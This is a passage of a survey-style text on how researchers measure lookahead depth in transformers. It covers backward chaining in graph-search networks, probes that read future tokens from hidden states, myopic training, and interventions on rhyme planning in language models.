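The required lookahead also depends on the wrong branches. If one of two branches is an immediate dead end, a solver can pick the other without tracing it, however far away the goal is. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the required lookahead as the length of the correct path or of the longest alternative branch, whichever is smaller. In randomly generated graphs, it is usually only one or two steps.

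### Climbing one edge per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 binary trees of 16 nodes, with the edges shuffled. The network had to write out the path from the root to a given leaf, one node at a time. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

On the small tree above, their mechanism would work like this:

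1. Layer 1 copies each parent to the position of its child in the edge list, so the position of 6 now also holds 1. It also copies the goal, 6, to the last position in the text, where the network makes its prediction.
2. Layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 6 and copies its parent, 1, to the last position.
3. Layer 3 does the same for 1 and copies 9.
4. Layer 4 copies 4, which is the start, so the climb ends.

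Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. Since layer 1 only prepares the edges, six layers can climb at most five edges.

Linear probes support the account of layer 1. A probe on the child's position recovers the full edge with an F1 of 0.11 before that layer and 1.00 after it. To test the climb, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a stricter method related to activation patching. They replaced the output of one layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This test is more specific than patching a whole square in chess.

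The network also has two ways of solving longer paths. While the last position climbs from the goal, other positions climb from other nodes of the tree. These positions hold commas and other tokens that the network no longer needs, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. They come before the goal in the text, so the network builds their partial paths without information about the goal. Later layers join a partial path to the main one where the two overlap, somewhat as the Sokoban network joins pieces of route. A linear probe recovered the partial paths with an F1 of about 93%. Patching the register tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost none at five, and a significant effect beyond that.

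When neither mechanism reaches far enough, the network favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This heuristic works well on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few side branches.

The network therefore has no single lookahead depth. Its main mechanism covers five edges, and merging extends this by an amount that varies between trees. A correct first move on a path of 13 edges may reflect a lookahead of one. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. They report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

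### Stacking blocks with a language model

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for future steps in two language models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. The task was Blocksworld, which involves rearranging piles of coloured blocks into a given goal state. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps, so the longest plans, at six steps, contain three block moves. After fine-tuning, the models produced a fully correct plan for 61% and 63% of the hardest puzzles. The researchers analysed 400 correctly solved puzzles.

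They trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the colour named at each later step. At step 1, a linear probe on Llama predicted the colour at step 6 with 0.51 accuracy. Accuracy was lower for more distant steps, and it rose for any given step as that step came closer. The nonlinear probes showed the same trend.

With a threshold of 50%, this gives a decodable depth of six steps, counting the present one. The result only just passes, at 0.51, which is the best among several probes. With 80 test puzzles, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Men and colleagues also give no baseline. Some future colours may be easy to guess from the goal state, which is in the prompt, so a probe on the raw text would be needed to tell how much the model had computed.

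In their causal test, Men and colleagues blocked attention to the colours in all the steps already written, then restored one step at a time. Restoring step 2 raised the probability of the correct answer at step 6 by 0.24. They conclude that the model is not greedy, meaning that it prepares for more than the next step. But a greedy model would also need to read its earlier moves to know where the blocks are now. The test does not yield a causal depth because it changes the record of past steps rather than a representation of future ones.

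A six-step plan does not require six steps of lookahead. In the paper's Blocksworld example, the white block sits on top of a pile that has to be taken apart, so it has to move first regardless of the later moves. Xu and colleagues avoided Blocksworld because shallow rules of thumb can do fairly well on it.

### How many hidden steps transformers learn

Xu and colleagues instead used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave the start and one of them ends at the goal. The small tree above is a star with two branches. The researchers trained each network on a single depth, with only the correct first move as the target, so it got no credit for tracing part of the path. Under these conditions, their eight-layer transformer learned the task only up to depth three.

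Saparov and colleagues got much further with six layers by training on a mixture of short and long lookaheads. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also solved 13 and 14, but nothing longer. They traced its computation by changing attention weights one at a time and recording which changes affected the answer. At each node's position, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double each time. They found this algorithm in nearly all the examples they tested on trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

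Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with *k* layers, for *k* of at least 3, can look ahead

1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps.

They did this by constructing suitable weights, so the result concerns what a network can do, not what it will learn. The gap between the two is large:

| Transformer | Where its weights came from | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
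| 6 layers | Training on lookaheads of 1 to 12 | 14 |
| 6 layers | Construction by hand | 9 |
| 8 layers | Training on one depth at a time | 3 |
| 8 layers | Training on written-out steps, which the researchers gradually removed | 6, with two branches |
| 8 layers | Construction by hand | 33 |

The designs differ in other ways (the networks of Saparov and colleagues and of Ma and Sojoudi let every position attend to later ones), but the two trained eight-layer networks come from the same study and have the same architecture. The training objective also matters. On stars with two paths of five nodes, *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that ordinary next-token training stays at 50%, no better than guessing, while training to predict several tokens at once succeeds.

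Larger models gain little depth. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on their star graphs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached three steps, and the best models, Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, reached five. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some with up to eight steps, although training directly on six-step puzzles had failed. They could only prompt GPT-5.4, which reached seven steps with three solved examples and its written reasoning switched off.

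Without the examples, GPT-5.4 gets a depth of five, which shows how fragile a threshold can be even when the required depth is known. At six steps with ten branches, its score corresponds to 25 correct answers out of 100, where guessing would give 10. The significance test required 26, so one more correct answer would have raised the depth to six. The Qwen models had 2,048 test puzzles each, enough for a score of 25% to pass easily.

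### Would a probe recover the known number?

No study seems to have trained a probe for each step of a path, applied a threshold and compared the resulting depth with the number of steps a network is known to compute. Brinkmann and colleagues came closest, but they used their probes to confirm parts of the mechanism. Xu and colleagues measured only accuracy and attention patterns. It is still possible to estimate what a probe would find.

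The easiest case is Brinkmann and colleagues' network when paths have at most five edges. Each layer adds one node to the path stored at the last position, so a linear probe there could probably read every step, and even a strict threshold should give the correct depth.

On a path of eight edges, the loose rule could fail badly. Five climbs from the goal reach back only to the third step. If merging doesn't supply the second step and the network picks its first move by the rule of thumb, the probe could decode every step except the second. The loose rule would then give a depth of 8 and the strict rule a depth of 1, which is closer to how the network chose its move.

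The goal is in the prompt, and after layer 1 a linear probe decodes it perfectly from the last position. Without a raw-input baseline, the loose rule therefore overestimates the lookahead depth, giving the full length of any path. Measuring accuracy over a whole written path can also overestimate depth, because on a star graph the rest of the path follows one edge at a time once the first node is given.

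A network may also use a faster method than the experimenter intended. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had transformers memorise a large star graph during training instead of reading it in the prompt. The networks gave nearby nodes similar internal vectors. Finding the first move then took something like a single comparison, however long the path was. Here the path length overstates the lookahead depth, so a probe that gave a lower number might be right.

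A probe can read intermediate results that the network doesn't use. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find the digit at position *D* of a number *N* written in base *B*. The obvious method divides *N* by *B* to the power *D*, and a linear probe at the position of *D* could read this quotient almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect). They then replaced the information passed from that position to the output with the corresponding information from another example. The answer never changed when the other example differed only in *N* or *B*, but almost always changed when it differed only in *D*. The output therefore used *D* from that position, not the quotient. Much of the quotient was readable even before training, so testing the probe on an untrained network would have given some warning.

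Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar pattern in networks that close nested brackets. Removing the directions that encode nesting depth barely lowered accuracy, while blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. However, their further tests suggest that the attention mechanism does use those directions.

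A probe can also underestimate lookahead depth. The networks of Saparov and colleagues store which nodes are reachable, but not necessarily their order. A probe trained to predict the fourth node on the path could therefore fail on a network that has looked 12 steps ahead, even though a probe for whether the goal is reachable from a given node would succeed. The information is also spread over the positions of many nodes, so a probe on the last position alone could miss most of it. A stronger probe on all positions would not reliably fix this, because it might trace the path itself from the edges. In a controlled grammar task, *Internal Planning in Language Models* also found that two-layer probes on all layers and positions gave inconclusive results about long-range planning.

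In a puzzle with two branches, a network can follow one branch to its end and, if the goal isn't there, choose the other. Xu and colleagues suspect that their small transformer did this, because it spread its attention evenly over both branches when there were two but concentrated it on the correct path when there were more. A network that follows the wrong branch in this way still looks the full distance ahead, but a probe for the nodes on the correct path might find none of them.

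## Reading future tokens from a language model's hidden states

Ordinary text has no best line of play and no known number of steps to look ahead, so the lookahead depth assigned to a language model depends heavily on the probe. A stronger probe often predicts tokens further ahead from the same activations. It may be extracting information that a weaker probe misses, or computing the later tokens itself.

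### Four readouts of one hidden state

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much of a model's coming output a single hidden state contains. They used GPT-J-6B, a language model with 28 layers. They took the hidden state at the last token of a passage, at one layer, and tried to predict the next four tokens that GPT-J would write. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, GPT-J continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" should then give "New" one token ahead, "York" two tokens ahead and "City" three tokens ahead. (Pal and colleagues start counting at 0, so their "N = 1" is the second token ahead.)

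They compared four readouts:

1. A linear map goes straight from the hidden state to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary.
2. A linear map predicts the final-layer hidden state at the later position, and GPT-J's own last step turns this into a token.
3. The researchers copy the hidden state into a run on an unrelated fixed prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". It replaces the hidden state of the prompt's last token at the same layer, and GPT-J's remaining layers process it.
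4. The fourth readout works like the third, but with a learned prompt. Instead of words, it uses ten trained vectors, which the researchers adjust until the output matches GPT-J's original output as closely as possible.

The learned prompt does best at layer 14. The accuracies there for the second token ahead are:

| Readout | Passage ends in a token of under 4 characters | Passage ends in a longer token | Weighted average |
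|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to the vocabulary | 26.5% | 23.9% | 25% |
| Linear, to a later hidden state | 24.9% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Fixed prompt | 21.8% | 18.0% | 20% |
| Learned prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% | 49% |

A bigram baseline, which uses only counts of which token follows which, scores 20.1%. If accuracy on a token must beat this baseline by 10 points for the token to count, the second token fails with either linear map and passes easily with the learned prompt. For multi-token names, the best readout scored 44%, 42% and 37% on the second, third and fourth tokens. If the baseline stays near 20% at the longer distances, the learned prompt gives a depth of four, the greatest distance tested. The linear maps give a depth of one at this layer.

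The comparison is uneven, however. The linear maps receive only the hidden state, while both prompt readouts also receive the token "New" when they predict "York", and the first three tokens when they predict the fourth. "York" is easy to guess from "New" alone, and three real tokens narrow down the fourth even more. This probably helps explain why accuracy fell by only 7 points between the second token and the fourth.

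A fairer baseline would use the same prompt and intermediate tokens without the transplanted hidden state. The fixed prompt gives a rough idea of how that baseline would score. It does about as well as the bigram counts, so much of its success may come from the intermediate token. The learned prompt's 49% is harder to explain this way because its ten vectors are the same for every passage, so the hidden state must be supplying a good deal of information about what comes next.

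The sample also favours predictable text, because Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, much as the chess researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved. Even within this sample, the learned prompt's accuracy on the second token ranged from 26% when the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. A single lookahead depth for GPT-J therefore averages over passages that differ widely in how well the second token can be predicted from the hidden state.

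### How a stronger probe adds depth

Suppose the hidden state at "in" encodes the next token, "New", but not the token after it. Even a linear probe can predict "York" by learning that it often follows "New". A stronger probe can combine "New" with other information in the hidden state and predict "Orleans" when the passage is about Louisiana. In both cases the second token comes from the probe, and GPT-J may not compute it until it has generated "New".

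Of these probes, the learned prompt can do the most computation of its own, because it passes the hidden state to the remaining layers of GPT-J. Those layers contain the model's own knowledge of language and can carry out much of the computation that GPT-J would do at the next token anyway. The number of trained parameters is therefore a misleading measure of a probe's power. The learned prompt can compute far more complex functions than the map to a later hidden state, but it has only ten trained vectors, while the map has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million.

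A powerful enough probe could make the measured depth unlimited, even for a model that never computes anything beyond its next token. If GPT-J always generates its most likely token, the passage determines everything that follows. A probe that can imitate GPT-J could therefore predict every later token from any set of activations that still contains the whole passage.

### Description length or the best available probe

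Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a score that takes into account how hard the probe has to work. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender knows the future tokens. The sender transmits the tokens in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A token that the probe expects takes few bits, and a surprising one takes many. The total is

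*L* = *n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1),

where *n*₁ is the number of tokens in the first block, *K* is the number of possible tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the next one. The description is short if the probe predicts well and learns quickly. Voita and Titov say the measure captures both the probe's quality and "the amount of effort" needed to reach it.

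Measuring description length instead of accuracy can change the lookahead depth assigned to a network. In an invented example with 1,000 test passages and 16 equally common tokens, it takes 4 bits to encode each passage's token without a probe, or 4,000 bits in total. For the token two positions ahead, the probe needs 100 examples before the encoding drops to 1 bit per token, so the total is 100 × 4 + 900 × 1 = 1,300 bits. For the token five positions ahead, it needs 800 examples to reach the same level, so the total is 800 × 4 + 200 × 1 = 3,400 bits. The probe ends up equally accurate at both distances, so an accuracy threshold would count both. A rule that the description must take less than half of the original 4,000 bits would count the second token but not the fifth.

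Pimentel and colleagues, by contrast, argue for using the strongest probe. For GPT-J, that is the learned prompt, which supports a depth of at least four.

Using description length tends to give a smaller depth, since later tokens usually take more training to decode. But it would not necessarily rank the linear maps above the learned prompt. Pal and colleagues trained the linear maps on 100,000 examples and the learned prompt on only 10,000, and the learned prompt still did better. Description length counts what a probe learns from the examples, but not the information already in GPT-J's frozen layers. To get a conservative depth from it, researchers would also have to exclude probes that use parts of a trained model. With that restriction and the 10-point margin, the linear maps' depth of one is the natural choice for GPT-J at layer 14.

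When a probe succeeds, the conservative figure for lookahead seems better, since the strongest probe could in the extreme case recover the model's whole continuation. When a probe fails, a strong probe's result seems better, because a strong probe is less likely to have missed something the model had computed.

### Preparing for later tokens

If a weak probe decodes a later token, the model may have computed the decoded information for later use, or it may have computed it to predict the next token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the first possibility pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs. For instance, recognising that a passage is about New York helps predict the next token and many tokens after it, so a model could compute this information only for the next token and still make it available for later ones.

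They separated the two by changing how models learn. In a transformer, each position draws on the hidden states of earlier positions, so an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. Write ℓⱼ for the error at position *j* and θᵢ for the weights as used at position *i*. Ordinary training follows the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ, over all *j* ≥ *i*.

The terms with *j* > *i* reward a position for helping later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still use information that earlier positions happen to compute, but its training doesn't encourage those positions to compute anything for later ones. The myopia gap is the myopic model's error minus an ordinary model's error.

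They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position *n*, a two-layer transformer receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch that is on with probability *p*. When the switch is off, the correct output is *x*ₙ. When it is on, the correct output is

sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀).

The value sin(10*x*ₙ) is not needed at position *n*, but it is needed at each of the next ten positions with probability *p*. After ordinary training, a linear probe could read this value at position *n* after the first layer. The probe could not have computed it from the input, because the correlation between *x* and sin(10*x*) is below 10⁻²⁰. The network computed the value even with *p* = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that it is not needed at any of the next ten positions. With *p* = 0.3, the ordinary model had a scaled error of 0.003 and the myopic model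 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always predicting zero.

The task also shows that a network can prepare for later outputs without predicting them. The value at position *n* may contribute to the output ten positions later, but at position *n* the network hasn't yet received the other nine numbers in that sum. A probe trained to predict that output from position *n* would do badly, and a lookahead depth based on that probe would not reflect the preparation.

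In ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, using the version with 124 million parameters:

| Model | Error on new text (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Next-token specialist, using the ordinary model's stored hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

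Access to earlier positions lowers the error by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94% of the benefit remains without training the model to prepare for later tokens. The specialist had the ordinary model's hidden states for all earlier positions and only had to predict the next token, yet it gained only 0.02. The ordinary model therefore gives up very little accuracy on the present token to help later ones. For a model of this size, most of what a probe can read about future tokens is probably breadcrumbs.

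The GPT-2 result may not hold for larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopia gap grew with size. They started from models that had already completed ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how much each model had to relearn. Still, the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to current models, which are far larger than 2.8 billion parameters.

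The myopia gap combines the benefits to all later positions, so it does not give a lookahead depth. To measure how far ahead preparation is useful, one could remove only the training terms more than *k* positions ahead and find the largest *k* at which this still raises the error. This would not require a probe.

### Tele-Lens and the two-token figure

The figure of two tokens comes from Tele-Lens, the probe that Xu and colleagues built for *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (They are a different group from the Xu and colleagues who studied star graphs.) For an activation *H* and a distance δ of up to eight tokens, the probe computes

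*H*′ = GeLU((*H* + *e*(δ)) *A*) *B*

and passes *H*′ to the language model's own last step, which gives a probability for every token. The learned vector *e*(δ) specifies the distance. The matrix *A* reduces the activation to 256 numbers, GeLU applies a simple nonlinear function to each of them, and *B* expands the result to full size. The nonlinear step lets the probe compute functions that a linear probe cannot, but only 256 numbers can pass through it. The probe is therefore stronger than a linear map in one respect and weaker in another.

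Xu and colleagues applied it to written reasoning on 12 tasks. Three require explicit step-by-step work, five involve mathematics or logic, and four test knowledge or reading. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks. They regard the smaller model as an upper bound on planning because its reasoning is shorter and more regular.

The two-token figure comes from the last layer of this smaller model and uses a threshold of 50% accuracy for the probe's five best guesses. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B, so its depth could be smaller at the same threshold. Foresight extended further on tasks whose reasoning follows a fixed pattern. In one of them, the model lists the edges of a path as numbered lines, so the format alone makes the next line number and the arrow between two nodes predictable. With no baseline, the 50% threshold counts correct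 predictions of these tokens in full.

Counting the probe's five best guesses is reasonable, since a language model usually samples from several plausible tokens, but it can increase the lookahead depth. Suppose the correct token is the probe's first guess 60%, 35% and 20% of the time at distances of one, two and three, and among its first five guesses 85%, 55% and 40% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, the depth is one if only the first guess counts and two if all five do. Pal and colleagues report a different "top five" score, in which the probe's single best guess is right if it is among GPT-J's own five most likely tokens.

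Xu and colleagues also tried to decode the final answer while the model was still reasoning. In the parity task, the model decides whether a certain digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. After the model processed the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, against 0.50 for guessing. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B.

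The whole sequence is in the prompt, so the models could have computed in advance whether the last digit matches. Tele-Lens scored at chance, which is fairly good evidence that they didn't, partly because the probe is nonlinear. The final count is odd if exactly one of two things is true: the count so far is odd, or the last digit matches. Unlike a linear probe, a nonlinear one can combine two separate facts in this way. Tele-Lens could therefore have predicted the answer from an activation that held both facts in a readable form, even if the model hadn't combined them.

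On easier tasks, such as commonsense questions, the probe could often decode the final answer near the start of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B writes about 2,090 characters on an average commonsense question, so the answer comes several hundred tokens later. Under the loose rule, this could give the model a depth of several hundred tokens, compared with two or less when the probe predicts ordinary tokens. Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a rough guess rather than a plan. On almost all tasks, the signal was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to skip the reasoning. A model can guess an answer without representing any of the steps to it, so answer probes and token probes should not share a depth scale.

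The researchers also used the probe to predict the total length of the reasoning. It did well on parity, where longer sequences need longer counts. It did badly on the path task, where the length depends on the distance between two nodes, which the model can't read directly from the prompt. Alone, the parity result could easily have looked like evidence that the model plans far ahead.

Tele-Lens only reads activations, so two tokens is a decodable depth, not a causal one. Pal and colleagues did intervene, by moving hidden states into other prompts. This tests whether a hidden state is sufficient to produce certain later tokens in a new context, but not whether GPT-J relies on those later tokens to predict the current one, so it doesn't give a causal depth either.

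### Mutual information between compressed activations

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe to predict the future at all. One of their objections to probes is that the score depends on how predictable the target is. Suppose one target is always 0, while another copies a number *X* half the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe on *X* makes no errors on the first target and many on the second, although only the second has anything to do with *X*. (A frequency baseline would expose this particular problem, since it would also score perfectly on the first target.)

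The method first compresses two sets of activations. One set covers the whole prompt, in every layer except the last. The other is the final-layer activation at a later position, from which the model computes its token there. A separate network learns to replace each set with one code from a short list, choosing codes that let it reconstruct the activations as accurately as possible. The main tests used 256 codes for the prompt and 64 for the later position. Training doesn't reward the network for predicting later tokens, so the compression can't learn to solve the task as a strong probe might.

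The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information,

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where the sum covers all pairs of codes. It is zero if the prompt's code gives no information about the later code, and it increases as one narrows down the other. Finally, they divide each value by the largest value in the same analysis:

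normalised score at distance *k* = *I*(prompt; position *k*) / largest *I* at any distance.

Small transformers learned two kinds of task. The first was to continue a sequence according to the fixed rules of an artificial grammar. The score was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. A larger model with over 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decline. The second task was to write a path through a graph from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On paths with four intermediate nodes, the score stayed comparatively high for all four. So models of the same design can have short or long horizons depending on the task.

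However, the two curves cover different distances, since the grammar curve takes ten tokens to fall to a fifth and the path curve ends after four nodes. The high scores on paths also don't prove that the model has computed the route. The prompt's code summarises activations from the early layers, which still hold much of the list of edges, and the edges determine the possible routes. Compressing the raw text in the same way and measuring its mutual information with the later positions would show how much of the score comes from the text.

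Each graph contained two correct paths and at least one decoy that never reached the goal. When a model with ordinary training wrote one correct path, its prompt activations, by the same measure, shared 7.60 times as much information with the other correct path as with a decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The model therefore holds some information about a path it doesn't take, but this doesn't show that it compares the two paths.

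Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use these scores only for comparisons within one set-up and decline to treat them as an absolute measure of planning. They give three reasons:

- The number of codes limits the score. With 64 codes, the mutual information can't exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits, however much the activations share.
- Compression discards information. On the shorter path task, it reduces about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, so a low score may mean only that the code left something out.
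- Their questions require only relative comparisons, such as whether the prompt says more about the first generated token than about the fifth.

The normalisation is another reason for caution. If one model's activations share 3, 1.5 and 0.6 bits of information with the next three positions, and another's share 0.3, 0.15 and 0.06 bits, both models get scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Any threshold on the score gives them the same depth, even though the first model's activations share ten times as much information with each position.

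## Rhymes and other words chosen in advance

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end in a word that rhymes with the first line and also makes sense. If a language model leaves the choice of that word until the end, there may be no rhyming word that fits, so it helps to choose the word early and write towards it. In most other text, a model gains little by choosing a word long before writing it.

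Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether language models choose rhymes in advance. They intervene at different points in a couplet and count different effects as evidence.

### The starving rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to break Haiku's activations down into features, most of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

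In its account of the study, *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku choose other rhymes much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers could also insert a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, and get a line that ended in "green". The intervention worked only at the line break. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives the success rate for inserted words as 70% over 25 poems, and adds that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

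The experiment gives a lookahead depth of seven if an effect on the rhyme is enough, and four if the word being written has to change. "Rabbit" is the seventh word after the line break. But lookahead depth concerns the present output, and both versions of the line begin with "His hunger was". Changing the rhyme first alters the fourth word, where Haiku writes either "like" or "a", and "rabbit" is the fourth word counting from there. In some of the other poems, the whole second line changed.

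Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. In the description of the activation at the line break, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break.

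This changed the rhyme about half the time. In one of the new lines, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", the only other word that changed was the one just before the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that their method reconstructs it imperfectly.

### Patching the line break in fourteen models

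Ma and Rui looked for the same effect in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They had another model write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They then trained linear probes to predict the last word of the model's line from the activation at a single layer and position.

The rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. At that distance, the same kind of probe on general text did no better than guessing from token frequencies. The couplet probes at the line break did far better, and they also did much better than probes on the tokens of the second line, although those are closer to the rhyme. The line break's advantage over the first token of the second line grew with model size, from 0.11 in Gemma-3 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in Gemma-3 with 27 billion.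 In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero.

The general-text control shows that activations do not routinely reveal the eighth token ahead. It is less useful for deciding whether the couplet probe detects a word the model has already chosen. In general text, the eighth token could be almost anything, while the end of a couplet has to rhyme with a word the model has just processed. A probe can learn that "night" often follows "fright" and predict it correctly even if the model has not yet chosen it.

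Probes on the last word of the first line already did well in the earliest layers, where the activation contains little beyond the word itself. This is close to a raw-input baseline, and it suggests that much of the score at the line break could come from the first rhyme word. Training a probe on that word alone would show how much. The couplet probe's target is also easier in one respect because, like the Sokoban probe, it predicts what will happen but not when. The rhyme can come after six tokens or ten.

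To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched activations between pairs of prompts whose first lines end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They used five pairs and sampled the second line 20 times per pair at each layer. They then measured the share of sampled lines that rhymed with the word from the other prompt.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 redirected the rhyme in 63% of lines, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui found more convincing evidence in a second experiment, where they steered the model with average differences between rhyme schemes, using 100 first lines for each scheme. Steering at layers between 30 and 40 redirected the rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines.

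None of the other 13 models showed a comparable effect at the line break. The contrast is clearest when the patch covers every layer at once:

| Model | Redirected by patching the last word of line one | Redirected by patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-1B | 59% | 2% |
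| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word works in the early layers and loses most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only the route from the last word through these heads to the line break redirected 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of patching the whole activation.

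The prompts Ma and Rui list include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". In their sample completions, the model adds three to six more words, ending with the rhyme. The rhyme is therefore six to nine words past the line break but only three to six from where the model starts writing. Because the prompt fixes the first three words, this experiment can't show whether the line break would have influenced them.

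### Where an intervention acts and when it matters

A model may choose its rhyme early even if patching the line break has no effect. The original rhyme word, at the end of the first line, is still in the text, and every later token can attend to it directly. Qwen3-32B could have used that word, rather than the activations at the line break, to choose its rhyme early.

Maar and colleagues found that even Gemma-3-27B has both routes. They blocked attention from later tokens to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed well when either one was blocked, but did badly when both were. This is the backup problem that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

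An effect at the last word is also hard to interpret, because it shows that the model uses the word but not when. In the first few layers, replacing the activation of "fright" with that of "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme will then tend to rhyme with "fear", including one that attends back to the word only when the rhyme is due.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found such a late lookup in Qwen-3 models. The larger models do little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They direct attention to the end of the first line, and the model copies the rhyme sound forward from there.

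The same explanation could apply to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. The model could store the rhyme sound there and not use it until it predicts the last word, and patching the line break would still change the rhyme. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model normally uses the information at the line break or responds to it only when a patch inserts it.

Jacopin's experiments show how much the position of an intervention matters. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin suppressed the features for one rhyme and injected a feature for "around", one token at a time across a four-line prompt. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 except when the intervention was at the prompt's last token, which raised it to 46%. The spike resembles the one in Haiku, but the last token comes directly before the rhyme, so the distance is one token. A note Jacopin added in July 2026 reports that the same intervention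 at the line break has no effect in either Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B.

### Words that lead up to the rhyme

To separate early planning from late lookup, one has to examine the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues did this in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and generated 105 first lines for each. For two families, they computed

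steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the original rhyme).

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, and in most of them it did so about as often as the model rhymes correctly without steering. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with that of Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma2.

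The test for the words in between has three steps:

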